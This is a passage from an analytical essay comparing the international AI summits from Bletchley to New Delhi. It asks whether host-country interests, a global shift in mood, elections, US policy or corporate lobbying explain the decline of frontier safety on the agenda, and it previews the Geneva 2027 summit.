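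Besides leaving out frontier AI, the declaration never uses the words "safe", "safety", "inclusion" or "inclusive". The group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". American officials had reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity in Paris, and the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute. Judging from the wording, India seems to have given up two of its own theme words to get an American signature, though the negotiators may have had other reasons.

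Negotiators had nearly settled the declaration before the leaders arrived. On 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which matches the final version almost word for word. India still released the declaration a day later than most people expected. In The Pioneer's *AI summit draws $250 bn infra commitments*, Vaishnaw said that foreign ministers were still discussing it with India. He also said that the Paris summit had about 60 signatories, that India had already passed 70, and that he expected to pass 80. Since the wording hardly changed, India probably used the extra day to collect signatures.

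By 21 February, 86 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development had endorsed the declaration, exceeding his figure of 80. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards.

The omission of frontier AI is weak evidence of what India wanted, because the American government of 2026 might have rejected a passage on catastrophic risk whichever country was host. The programme, which had only one working group on safety, is better evidence.

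### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to test their systems more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially those of poorer countries.

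Singh had asked for a slightly stronger commitment on usage data. He wanted companies to give "sovereign governments" access to the data so they could plan how to retrain workers, and he described the talks as a "work in progress". The companies agreed to share only aggregated insights. Anthropic was already publishing information of this kind, so the promise required little new from it.

Both commitments suit India. It has 22 official languages and, as a large exporter of software and office services, a strong interest in knowing which jobs AI is replacing. But the benefits go well beyond India. Better testing in more languages is partly a safety measure, because tests in English can miss that a model behaves worse in Hindi or Swahili. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes the commitments as an approach to governance centred on jobs,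 language and access. This is a reasonable description of the Indian organisers' aims, and it makes the summit look less like a simple retreat from governance.

The commitments leave out the provisions on severe risks and the stopping conditions that companies had accepted in Seoul. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes two experts who want stricter rules but reacted differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that child safety, national security and loss of control were being discussed "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors.

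### Home-grown models and $270 billion in pledges

India's interest in its own AI industry predates the summit. Its 2018 national AI strategy, under the slogan "AI for All", concentrated on health care, farming, education and cities, a focus close to that of the 2026 programme. Two weeks before the opening, Vaishnaw said he expected companies to launch more than 200 specialised Indian models during the event, according to a report carried by LexisNexis (2026). He added that nearly $70 billion was already flowing into AI infrastructure and that the figure could double by the end of the summit. Another host would have had no reason to plan a launch for Indian models, so this evidence meets both conditions for supporting the host-interest explanation.

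The launch also gave AI sovereignty a practical meaning for India. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reports that three governments used the term differently. India meant building its own capability, and it used the summit to launch domestic models. President Emmanuel Macron meant independence from concentrated technological power, and he praised India for choosing small language models that run on smartphones. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, meant that countries should own and use the best technology available, which in practice would mostly be American.

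Vaishnaw announced more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital for "deep tech", meaning start-ups based on advanced science and engineering. He was careful to call these sums pledges and commitments, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure*.

Most of the infrastructure money seems to be Indian. The conglomerate Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years. Adani, another conglomerate, promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. If the official total includes both, two domestic companies account for more than four-fifths of it. During the summit, Vaishnaw forecast over $200 billion within two years, which is hard to reconcile with those longer periods. Two American investment firms promised most of the venture capital. Lightspeed promised $10 billion, and General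 Catalyst promised $5 billion over five years.

Some of the foreign pledges had been made before 2026 or also covered other countries. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion across all developing countries by 2030, and it had already committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025. In July, IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) still described the large technology companies' plans as commitments for the next few years.

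Actual investment has been far smaller than the pledges. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that private investors put $4.1 billion into AI in India in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The pledges are more than 60 times the 2025 figure, though a count of private AI investment may leave out many data centres. Basu also found that only 3.5 per cent of Indian firms paid for AI software, compared with 23.1 per cent of American firms. In October 2026, Business Today put AI investment at $15 billion in India and $757 billion in the United States.

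Whether the pledged money arrives hardly matters for judging the industry motive, since a host can want investment and fail to get it. The pledges are weaker evidence than they look, because Reliance and Adani didn't need an international summit to announce projects in their own country. They do show that the government wanted the announcements made at the summit and counted them.

### A voice for poorer countries

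Well before the AI summit, India was presenting itself as the voice of the "Global South", a common name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. During its G20 presidency in 2023, it held a separate online summit for developing countries and helped the African Union join the group. The theme of that presidency, *Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam* (Sanskrit for "the world is one family"), also appears in the AI summit's New Delhi Declaration, in the section on access to AI.

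Indian officials talked openly about how this role would help the country's standing. Vaishnaw said the company commitments put India "at the forefront of building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", the newspaper DT Next reported. His running count of signatures also suggests a concern with India's standing.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes how the Indian government also took up the language of "middle powers" after Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's speech in Davos that winter. The idea was that such countries could form a third path beside the United States and China. But during the week of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supplies and counter China's AI efforts. Governments that want independence may still need chips, as France had found, but joining the alliance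 made India a less convincing alternative to the United States.

Poorer countries received rather little. In January, Lele and Pradhan had urged India to lead a multilateral arrangement in which countries with spare computing power would share it with researchers from the Global South. The declaration contains no such arrangement, only the voluntary charter, while India promised 20,000 more graphics processors for its own national programme. This suggests that India found it easier to win recognition as the leader of developing countries than to obtain resources for them. Its concern for them may still be sincere, since shared computing would have been expensive and hard to negotiate.

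### The summit in the spring campaigns

Assam, Kerala, Puducherry, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal elected new assemblies that spring, with results on 4 May (DW, 2026). India holds state elections in most years, so the timing alone proves little, and the speeches are more useful evidence.

On 20 February, members of the youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, took off their shirts inside the venue to protest against Prime Minister Narendra Modi and a trade deal with the United States. Two days later, Modi asked a crowd in Meerut, in Uttar Pradesh, "Were you proud of this AI conference?" He accused Congress of "dirty and naked politics", according to NewsX's *PM Modi Slams Congress Over 'Shirtless' AI Summit Protest*. Deccan Chronicle's *INC Has Become Muslim League-Maoist Cong, Tries to Defame Country* reports that he brought up the protest again in Rajasthan on 28 February.

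Modi did use the summit in a campaign in Assam, which, unlike those states, voted that spring. On 14 March, less than a month before the vote, he told a crowd in the Assamese town of Silchar that the summit had "created new hope globally" and that Congress had tried to defame it, according to the official transcript, PMINDIA's *PM's speech during the launch of various development works in Silchar, Assam*. He ended the speech by predicting the election result.

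Modi did not bring up the summit in every speech. On 1 March he spoke in Puducherry, which was also about to vote, and attacked Congress there too, but PMINDIA's *PM's address during the launch of various development projects in Puducherry* does not mention the summit. In Silchar it took up one passage of a long speech about roads, railways and tea gardens. Each time he raised the summit, he talked mainly about the protest, which the organisers could not have planned.

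The government's advance arrangements are better evidence of an electoral motive. It organised a campaign in which 250,946 people, many of them students, pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly. A government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later celebrated the resulting Guinness World Record beside an article headed "The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration". On the first day, exhibitors had to leave the hall around midday for a visit by Modi, and the gates stayed closed until about 6 p.m., according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026). An electoral motive would help explain why India held such a huge public event, but it explains much less about the themes, because Modi could have taken credit for a summit on almost any subject.

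The publicity also worked against him. Roy (2026) reports in *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* that a professor from Galgotias University, a private institution, showed state television a robotic dog called Orion and said the university had developed it. Internet users recognised it as the Go2, a $1,600 machine from the Chinese company Unitree. The authorities ordered the university off its stand, and it apologised. Two officials admitted that the episode had embarrassed India, which was hosting a summit about home-grown technology.

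Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle" that put Indian data at risk while showing off Chinese products, Deccan Chronicle reported. Modi's party, the BJP, replied that Gandhi tarnished India's image whenever the world praised the country. After the Meerut speech, a Congress spokesman complained that Modi was diverting attention from jobs, prices and farm incomes. The argument lasted for months, and in June Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* described a "political storm" over criticism of the summit by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both parties evidently thought the summit was worth fighting over, but there is no sign that it changed many votes.

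### Companies and civil society

The best-known photograph from New Delhi shows Modi holding hands with a row of technology executives, most of them from American companies. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, joked that anyone who saw only the photos would think the summit was "exclusively about Silicon Valley's Impact in India". He added that, away from the cameras, he had seen strong demand for open-source and locally adapted AI.

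The organisers let civil society in, but kept it away from the main decisions. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit India with accrediting outside events and putting civil society sessions on the official programme. A meeting held by Hickok and colleagues drew more than 400 experts. But the organisers did not admit civil society groups on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. The paper says civil society was granted its terms of inclusion and had not negotiated them.

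Alanoca and Okolo are harsher, complaining of "corporate capture". They also report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, said the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson raised this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

These critics want a larger role for groups like their own, but the facts about access are specific and Nolan's reporting supports the general picture. Among American companies, OpenAI became the first customer of a new data-centre unit at the Indian company TCS, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India was its second-largest market.

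It is less clear that the companies chose the agenda. The critics mostly describe who was on stage and who could enter the room, and Indian officials had already published the themes the previous September. Hickok and colleagues themselves accept that the needs of poorer countries shaped the official programme. India wanted investment and famous guests, and the companies wanted Indian customers, so much of the companies' influence probably came through India's own industrial interests.

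### A change of mood or an older demand?

Singh explained the small role of frontier safety by saying that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park". In his account, the summit was following a change in world opinion. He told Transformer that the risks remained on the table, and he mentioned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence of them.

Some governments' behaviour supports him. Britain refused to sign the Paris text because it wanted more on national security. It signed the New Delhi text, although that is no more demanding and contains little on security beyond a remark that understanding it better "remains important". India's national interests can't explain Britain's decision to sign, although the British government may have decided that another refusal was not worth the trouble.

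The AI companies' statements do not fit Singh's account well. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. At the summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI could arrive within five years. If Brakel is right about the conversations in the corridors, specialists were more worried than before. Governments had become more interested in other subjects, but that does not mean everybody had become less worried about AI's risks. Singh also ran the programme that the new agenda promoted, so he had good reason to present that agenda as the natural one.

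Other observers think the agenda reflected what most developing countries wanted anyway. Brookings attributes the turn towards spreading and adopting AI to "the desire of much of the world to get in on AI" and to a fear of exclusion. This demand predates the summit. Lele and Pradhan mention a 2021 African blueprint for AI and a 2024 UN resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping countries build AI capacity. They also cite an estimate that the United States, China and Britain hold 95 per cent of the world's computing capacity, which gives almost every other government a reason to want more.

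This is a good argument against treating wider access as a purely Indian interest. A Kenyan or Brazilian government might well have chosen the same theme, though it would not have used the summit to launch Indian models. The argument applies equally to Singh's version. Most of the governments that wanted access in 2026 had wanted it in 2023, but Britain invited only 28 participants to Bletchley. The balance of opinion at the summits could therefore shift a long way because India invited more governments, even if none of them changed its mind.

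But wanting access did not require anyone to play down safety. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, complained to Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had included too little expertise from the Global South. Her answer was to use the summit to launch an AI safety research network for those countries. Lele and Pradhan, by contrast, warned that rich countries could use "safe" and "responsible" AI as a cover for denying technology to poorer ones. They offered this as advice on protecting India's strategic interests, and phrased it as a defence of the whole Global South.

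## Comparing national interest with a worldwide change of mood, 2023 to 2026

Safety was the only official theme at Bletchley, one of three in Seoul, one of five in Paris and one of seven in New Delhi. The four hosts had different industries, alliances and voters. If each had simply followed its own interests, safety's share of the agenda should have risen at some summits and fallen at others. Its steady decline is the best argument that a worldwide change of mood shaped the agendas.

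After the New Delhi summit, Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, wrote that AI had "spooked governments" in 2023. By 2026, in Bologa's view, "that world has vanished" and governments treated AI mainly as an economic asset to win. Bologa pointed out that the New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the word "risk", which the Bletchley text repeats.

Governments that weren't hosting summits also changed their approach to regulation. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, reported that the EU was moving towards deregulation and that Japan had turned from tightening its rules to a mixture of European and American approaches. The summit hosts can hardly have caused these changes by choosing themes. Singh and Cuéllar (2026) discuss the same shift in *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, a Carnegie India podcast. Mariano-Florentino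 Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and one of very few people who attended all four summits, called the turn towards economic opportunity in Paris "predictable and reasonable", and thought Europeans had grown tired of being known mainly as regulators.

If four hosts with unrelated preferences came in random order, the chance that they would run steadily from most to least interested in safety would be 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. But Britain started the series in order to talk about safety, so only the order of the other three was open to chance. They can come in six orders, which raises the chance to about 17 per cent. The themes also exaggerate the decline, since ministers in Seoul went further on severe risks than they had at Bletchley. The decline is some evidence of a worldwide change of mood, but it doesn't rule out four hosts following their own interests.

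A defender of the host-interest explanation can also reply that the later hosts had related interests. South Korea, France and India are middle powers trying to catch up with the United States and China. CEPA puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity below 5 per cent. A government in that position has an obvious reason to hold a summit about investment and access, even if it is as worried about frontier AI as ever.

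Britain is a problem for this reply because it was also a middle power in 2023. GIGA groups it with India, Canada, Japan and South Korea as advanced economies looking for a competitive advantage in AI. The reply also makes the host-interest explanation much less interesting, because if nearly every country wants to catch up, nearly every host would choose a similar agenda and it would hardly matter which country was the host.

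### India before and after Bletchley

In late 2023, when worry about AI was at its height, India hosted two other meetings, one before Bletchley and one after. *AI Safety*, a critical essay by the computer scientist Deepak P (2024), describes a "newfound global enthusiasm around AI safety" that November and December. If agendas simply followed the mood, India's meetings should have resembled Britain's.

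The meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of 29 members that sponsors practical AI projects, is the more useful of the two for comparison. Its ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December, six weeks after Bletchley. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists misinformation, unemployment and unfairness among the risks of AI, which are similar to the risks Britain had left off its own agenda. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, the two dangers Britain had put at the centre.

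The GPAI ministers also supported India's plan to promote fair access to "AI computing, high-quality diverse datasets, algorithms" and other resources as lead chair in 2024. Twenty-six months later, Abhishek Singh gave almost the same list when he described the goals of the New Delhi summit. The ministers made sustainable farming a new priority for GPAI, and India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke afterwards about uses of AI in health care and agriculture, according to Outlook Business' *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration* (2023).

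India therefore already wanted much of its 2026 agenda when the mood favoured safety. A later change of mood can't have caused India to want it, though it may have made other governments more willing to accept it.

GPAI is an imperfect comparison for the AI summits because it exists to run applied projects, so any host would probably have talked about useful applications. Japan was still the lead chair that December, although the ministers explicitly attributed the plan for wider access to India. The GPAI text also differed from Bletchley's in emphasis. Deepak P found it "more pro-innovation" than the British text but noted that it also put "safe" first among the adjectives for good AI.

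The other meeting was the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023, two months before Bletchley. The G20 leaders promised "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would maximise the benefits of AI while taking account of the risks. "Pro-innovation" was already a British slogan. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to Boris Johnson's government, which used it for digital regulation in 2021 and for AI in 2022. Britain could easily have asked for the phrase, so it is weak evidence of an Indian reaction to British anxiety about AI. The passage on access to computing power is much better evidence of India's influence.

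### The G7 and G20 under other presidencies

Brazil and South Africa held the G20 presidency after India, and the emphasis on safety in G20 texts did not steadily decline. A steady decline would be expected if one worldwide mood determined what governments said about AI.

In November 2024, under Brazil's presidency, the G20 leaders kept the pro-innovation wording and added workers' concerns about AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of leaders declaration on artificial intelligence at 2024 Brazil G20 summit*. Two months earlier, Brazil had steered the digital ministers towards AI "for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction" (G20, 2024). In Johannesburg in November 2025, the G20 leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative and encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities".

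The leaders in Johannesburg also repeated the list of concerns from New Delhi (human rights, transparency, fairness, human oversight and so on) in almost the same words. But they changed the stated aim from ensuring "responsible" AI in 2023 to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2025. So safety language became slightly more prominent in the G20 while it was disappearing from the AI summits.

Each presidency thus added something of its own to a shared text that hardly changed, which fits the weak version of the host-interest explanation well. The additions were small, though. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted only five commitments on AI among the 195 made in Johannesburg. The G20 has also been chaired by several developing countries in a row, and a run of similar hosts can look like a trend in world opinion. Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments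 on climate action* (2025) quotes the South African host as saying that the presidency had built on the "developmental agenda" of Indonesia, India and Brazil.

The G7, whose members are all rich democracies, gives more support to the global-mood explanation. Under Japan's presidency in May 2023, its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI. That December they endorsed a framework for the most advanced models. *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (Rapson, 2024) calls it the first successful framework of its kind. As hosts in 2023, Japan and Britain concentrated on the same kind of system despite having different industries and alliances, so worry about frontier AI was evidently not confined to Britain.

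Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 produced 25 commitments on AI. In the list Kirton reproduces, nine concerned work, including a promise of an action plan on AI in the workplace. The members also promised closer cooperation between their AI institutes on managing risk. A year later, Canada persuaded them to issue a separate statement on AI for prosperity. The leaders wanted small firms to go from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered", and called for faster adoption in the public sector and more energy for data centres (G7, 2025).

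From 2023 to 2025, the G7's focus moved from advanced models to adoption, much as the AI summits' did. Frontier AI returned to the agenda in June 2026, when France hosted the G7 in Evian. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to examine the opportunities and risks of rapidly improving frontier models. They also asked the group's cybersecurity experts to share more information about these models. Four months earlier, governments in New Delhi had agreed a declaration that does not mention frontier AI.

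### The same country at different times

The G7's return to frontier AI fits neither explanation well, because the host was France. Sixteen months after the Paris summit, Macron said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that the challenge was frontier models and "We must succeed in better regulating them". France still had the same president, nuclear power stations and interest in Mistral as before.

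On 12 June, three days before the G7 summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without warning. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members more anxious about depending on the United States. But France doesn't seem to have planned the summit around frontier models. As the leaders arrived, Digital Watch's *G7 summit to address supply chains, technology and economic growth* (2026) listed critical minerals, online child safety and international solidarity as the prominent subjects.

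This was only partly a return to Bletchley. Macron still wanted innovation and data centres, and he worried about models falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes and people who could threaten cybersecurity, which is a narrower concern than loss of control. The G7 members also wanted access to American models, for industrial reasons as much as for safety. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to systems from firms such as Anthropic, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 is also small, so France could raise frontier risks there without having to satisfy the hundred countries it had invited to Paris.

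Canada is a clearer case, because it hosted the G7 in 2018 and again in 2025, under two prime ministers from the same party and with Donald Trump as the American president both times. Kirton counts 24 commitments on AI in 2018, 21 of which dealt with risks. In the 2025 statement, only 8 out of 47 did. Canada had about the same AI industry and research community throughout, so its lasting interests don't explain this reversal well.

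However, the figures overstate the reversal. The 2018 list includes promises to involve women in developing AI and to encourage small firms to use it. Some of these must count as "risks" for the total to reach 21, whereas a 2025 promise to encourage girls to study science counts only under gender. On a stricter reading, about half of the 2018 commitments deal with a risk, still well above the 17 per cent that Kirton found in 2025. The 2018 risks were also mostly privacy, bias and digital security, and nobody at that summit was proposing to test models for loss of control.

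Britain changed its government between the AI summits of 2023 and 2025. The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 after promising to legislate on the most powerful AI models, which Rishi Sunak had declined to do. Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, report that it had still not done so. In January 2025, the new government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote of "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". A month later, it refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed the AI Safety Institute. According to GIGA, Britain and the United States were turning from leading the international safety discussion towards their own national security and legislation.

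Britain's size, laboratories and position between Washington and Brussels had barely changed since Bletchley. The national interest evidently depends on who defines it, which a theory based only on a country's economic position will miss. But the change of government doesn't fully explain the shift. Labour came to office promising more regulation of frontier AI than the Conservatives had offered, then put growth first within six months. Something else must have influenced ministers in those months, whether slow economic growth at home, the American election or the worldwide change of mood.

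Labour's change of emphasis also weakens the strong version of the host-interest explanation. A British government with the priorities of 2023 might have been able to hold another frontier safety summit in 2026, but by then the government had different priorities.

### What survived every change of host

Ministers commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and it has continued through three changes of host. Yoshua Bengio's team has published an edition before each later summit, starting with an interim one for Seoul. Neither France nor India had much reason to start such a project, and if hosts controlled everything, one of them could have let it lapse.

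The report has survived partly because it never depended on the hosts. The British institute has provided its secretariat throughout, and a host only has to find time for it in the programme. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill towards frontier safety than it might seem. It does show that a project with its own staff and money can continue regardless of which country is hosting.

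Other results of the early summits have continued. Singh and Cuéllar discuss the network of government safety institutes, including the American one, which the Trump administration renamed but kept. Cuéllar thinks the American institute is still "top-notch" at testing frontier models. Many of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul have published them, whatever their quality.

Governments' continued funding of frontier AI testing is also a problem for the global-mood explanation, because they would have had little reason to pay for it if they had stopped worrying about the technology. They seem to have moved much of the work into specialised institutes while their leaders talked publicly about growth.

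### The election calendar

| Summit | Leader | Nearest national election | Could the leader benefit at the polls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | General election, July 2024 (eight months later) | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol | Parliamentary election, April 2024 (six weeks earlier) | No, single term |
| Paris, February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron | Parliamentary election, June–July 2024 (seven months earlier) | No, barred from a third term |
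| New Delhi, February 2026 | Narendra Modi | General election, April–June 2024 (20 months earlier) | Only through state elections that spring |

Only Sunak was due to face a general election within 18 months of his summit, and he chose the agenda least likely to interest voters. Modi had the most obvious use for a public spectacle, but India's next general election was not due until 2029.

The electoral motive is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the summits' themes. It better explains their publicity, such as the livestreamed interview with Elon Musk or the crowds in New Delhi. A comparison with the G7 suggests the same. *2024 G7 Summit in Apulia* (2024), a June briefing by the consultancy APCO, contrasted Sunak and Macron, who both faced difficult elections, with the relatively secure Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Meloni's summit still produced more AI commitments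 than any earlier G7 summit. Four AI summits are far too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign that leaders under electoral pressure chose different subjects from other leaders.

### Could an interest explain any agenda?

An analyst can find a national interest to fit almost any summit agenda, because there are three motives to choose from and every country has several industries and diplomatic traditions. If Britain had held an investment summit in 2023, an analyst could plausibly have said that it wanted to attract American AI companies after leaving the EU. If India had held a safety summit in 2026, the explanation could have been that it wanted to be seen as a responsible power that protects poorer countries from dangerous foreign technology.

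Kirton's paper describes both the G7's attention to risk in 2018 and its shift towards rewards in 2025 as Canadian leadership. Both descriptions may be accurate, but if Canadian leadership is consistent with opposite agendas, it can't explain why Canada chose one of them in a given year.

This objection defeats arguments based on general themes such as innovation, trust or inclusion. It is much weaker where someone in the host country wrote down a specific interest before the summit, as the French AI commission did about American market dominance, South Korea about low-power chips, and India, at GPAI, about access to computing power. If India had held a safety summit instead, it would be hard to find an equally specific and early document to explain that choice.

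The global-mood explanation is at least as vulnerable. Nobody directly measures how worried governments are, so writers tend to infer the mood from what governments say at summits, as CEPA does when it compares the wording of the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. This is a fair way to describe a change, but it can't also explain the change. Independent evidence of the mood has to come from elsewhere, such as national laws, budgets or the G7, and that evidence is mixed.

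### Did the mood choose the hosts?

A subtler objection is that governments volunteer to host, so the worldwide mood may determine which ones offer. If five governments wanted a summit on AI safety and five wanted one to attract investment, the second group would not offer while the mood favoured safety, because few important guests would come. When the mood changed, the second group would offer instead of the first. Every agenda would match its host's interests, even though the mood had determined the order of the agendas. Evidence that a host's interest was sincere and long-standing would therefore not refute the objection.

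The dates count against the objection for South Korea and France, which agreed in November 2023 to hold summits, when enthusiasm for AI safety was strongest. Deepak P suggests that they signed up to avoid being left behind. They joined a series about safety and then broadened it, so they can't have become hosts because the mood favoured investment. The objection is stronger for India. In Paris in February 2025, after the mood had changed, it offered to host a summit. India already wanted a summit on development, but other governments were probably more willing to accept one in 2025 than they would have been at Bletchley.

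Rotation in the G7 and G20 provides a partial check, since governments there take turns hosting and don't have to wait for a favourable moment. IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025) lists the United States, Britain and South Korea as the next three G20 hosts. The order isn't completely fixed, and Saudi Arabia asked in 2023 to bring its turn forward. But Brazil in 2024 and South Africa in 2025 held the presidency because of the rotation, not because the world had become interested in workers or African computing. Both still influenced the text. Hosts can therefore influence an agenda even when they didn't get the role through a change of mood, though the G20 evidence suggests that the influence is modest.

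### American policy and the companies

Some of the change in summit declarations may have come from the US government rather than from the hosts or the general mood. The declarations' use of the word "safe" is a simple test of this.

| Text | American position | Adjectives for desirable AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI, New Delhi, December 2023 | Approved under Biden | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| G7, Apulia, June 2024 | Approved under Biden | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
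| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Refused under Trump | "safe" and "secure", among others |
| G7, Kananaskis, June 2025 | Approved under Trump | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" |
| G20, Johannesburg, November 2025 | Absent | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed under Trump | "secure and trusted" |

"Safe" appears in the main formula of the texts that the Biden administration approved and those that the Trump administration did not. It is missing from both texts that the Trump administration accepted, except in the title of an older G7 plan that the leaders cited in 2025. India hosted the first and last of these meetings, so its interests alone don't explain the difference. Six texts can't prove the point, but the pattern fits the American preference better than a steady decline in worry, because the word came back in Johannesburg when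 the Americans stayed away.

American policy seems to have affected mainly the wording. At Evian, the Trump administration accepted the passages about frontier AI risks, and its own order against Anthropic's models had helped bring the subject up for discussion. American policy also can't explain the broader agendas of Seoul and Paris, because those agendas predate Trump's election.

Critics more often blame the companies. In the opinion article *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam complains that technology firms use the summits to lobby governments to adopt more AI. About 150 academics attended in New Delhi, compared with many hundreds of people from industry, and Modi held a round table with chief executives but not with universities. As an academic, Nadesalingam has a stake in the argument, and attendance figures don't show that anyone changed the themes.

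Company lobbying can also explain both the rise and the fall of AI safety as a topic. In early 2024 Deepak P argued that the heads of large technology companies liked the talk of AI safety because it gave their business a respectable cover. Two years later, Nadesalingam argued that the same companies benefit from dropping it. Either may be right, since companies' interests can change and different firms want different things. But the explanation needs further evidence about when lobbying favors safety and when it works against it.

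The clearest signs of lobbying concern AI adoption. When G7 technology ministers met in Montreal in December 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, helped organise a side lunch on "AI Adoption and Infrastructure". Kirton wrote the paper on the G7's record for that lunch. Six months later in Evian, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session with G7 leaders for the first time, but that session was about access to frontier models and the threats they might pose. Bitter notes that France also invited the head of a leading AI company from every other G7 country, plus one from India. The hosts hoped these rivals would eventually make them less dependent on the American companies.

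## Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028: what each explanation predicts

Between 2023 and 2026 the two explanations were hard to separate, because successive hosts wanted growth while governments in general were also becoming keener on it. By December 2026 the two explanations predict different agendas. Senior politicians are again worried about the most advanced AI, but the next two hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both have good reasons to hold a summit about investment in AI and its use.

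### The Swiss plans

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's cabinet, gave it the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second priority allows discussion of frontier safety but doesn't require it. Delegates could spend both days on the safe use of AI in hospital software and data protection without discussing loss of control.

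The cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the preparations. She led CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva that many governments jointly fund, from 2016 to 2025. The government expects the main event to cost around CHF 6 million and says sponsors will not influence its direction, official agenda or political results.

Albert Rösti, the minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications, is in charge of the summit. In September he told a business forum that the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He expected companies and researchers to supply the "innovation" in the theme and the state to supply the "trust". Rösti may have chosen his emphasis to suit the audience,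 as Rishi Sunak probably did at London Tech Week. But he had been just as cautious about regulation in July, when he said that international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

Two days before that remark, Rösti had spoken at a United Nations meeting on AI governance on behalf of about 40 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named three threats: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also said that Switzerland would use its summit to press for developing countries to take part in AI. None of the three threats is a frontier safety concern, although a list agreed among about 40 governments is an imperfect guide to Switzerland's own views.

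### Swiss interests on paper since 2025

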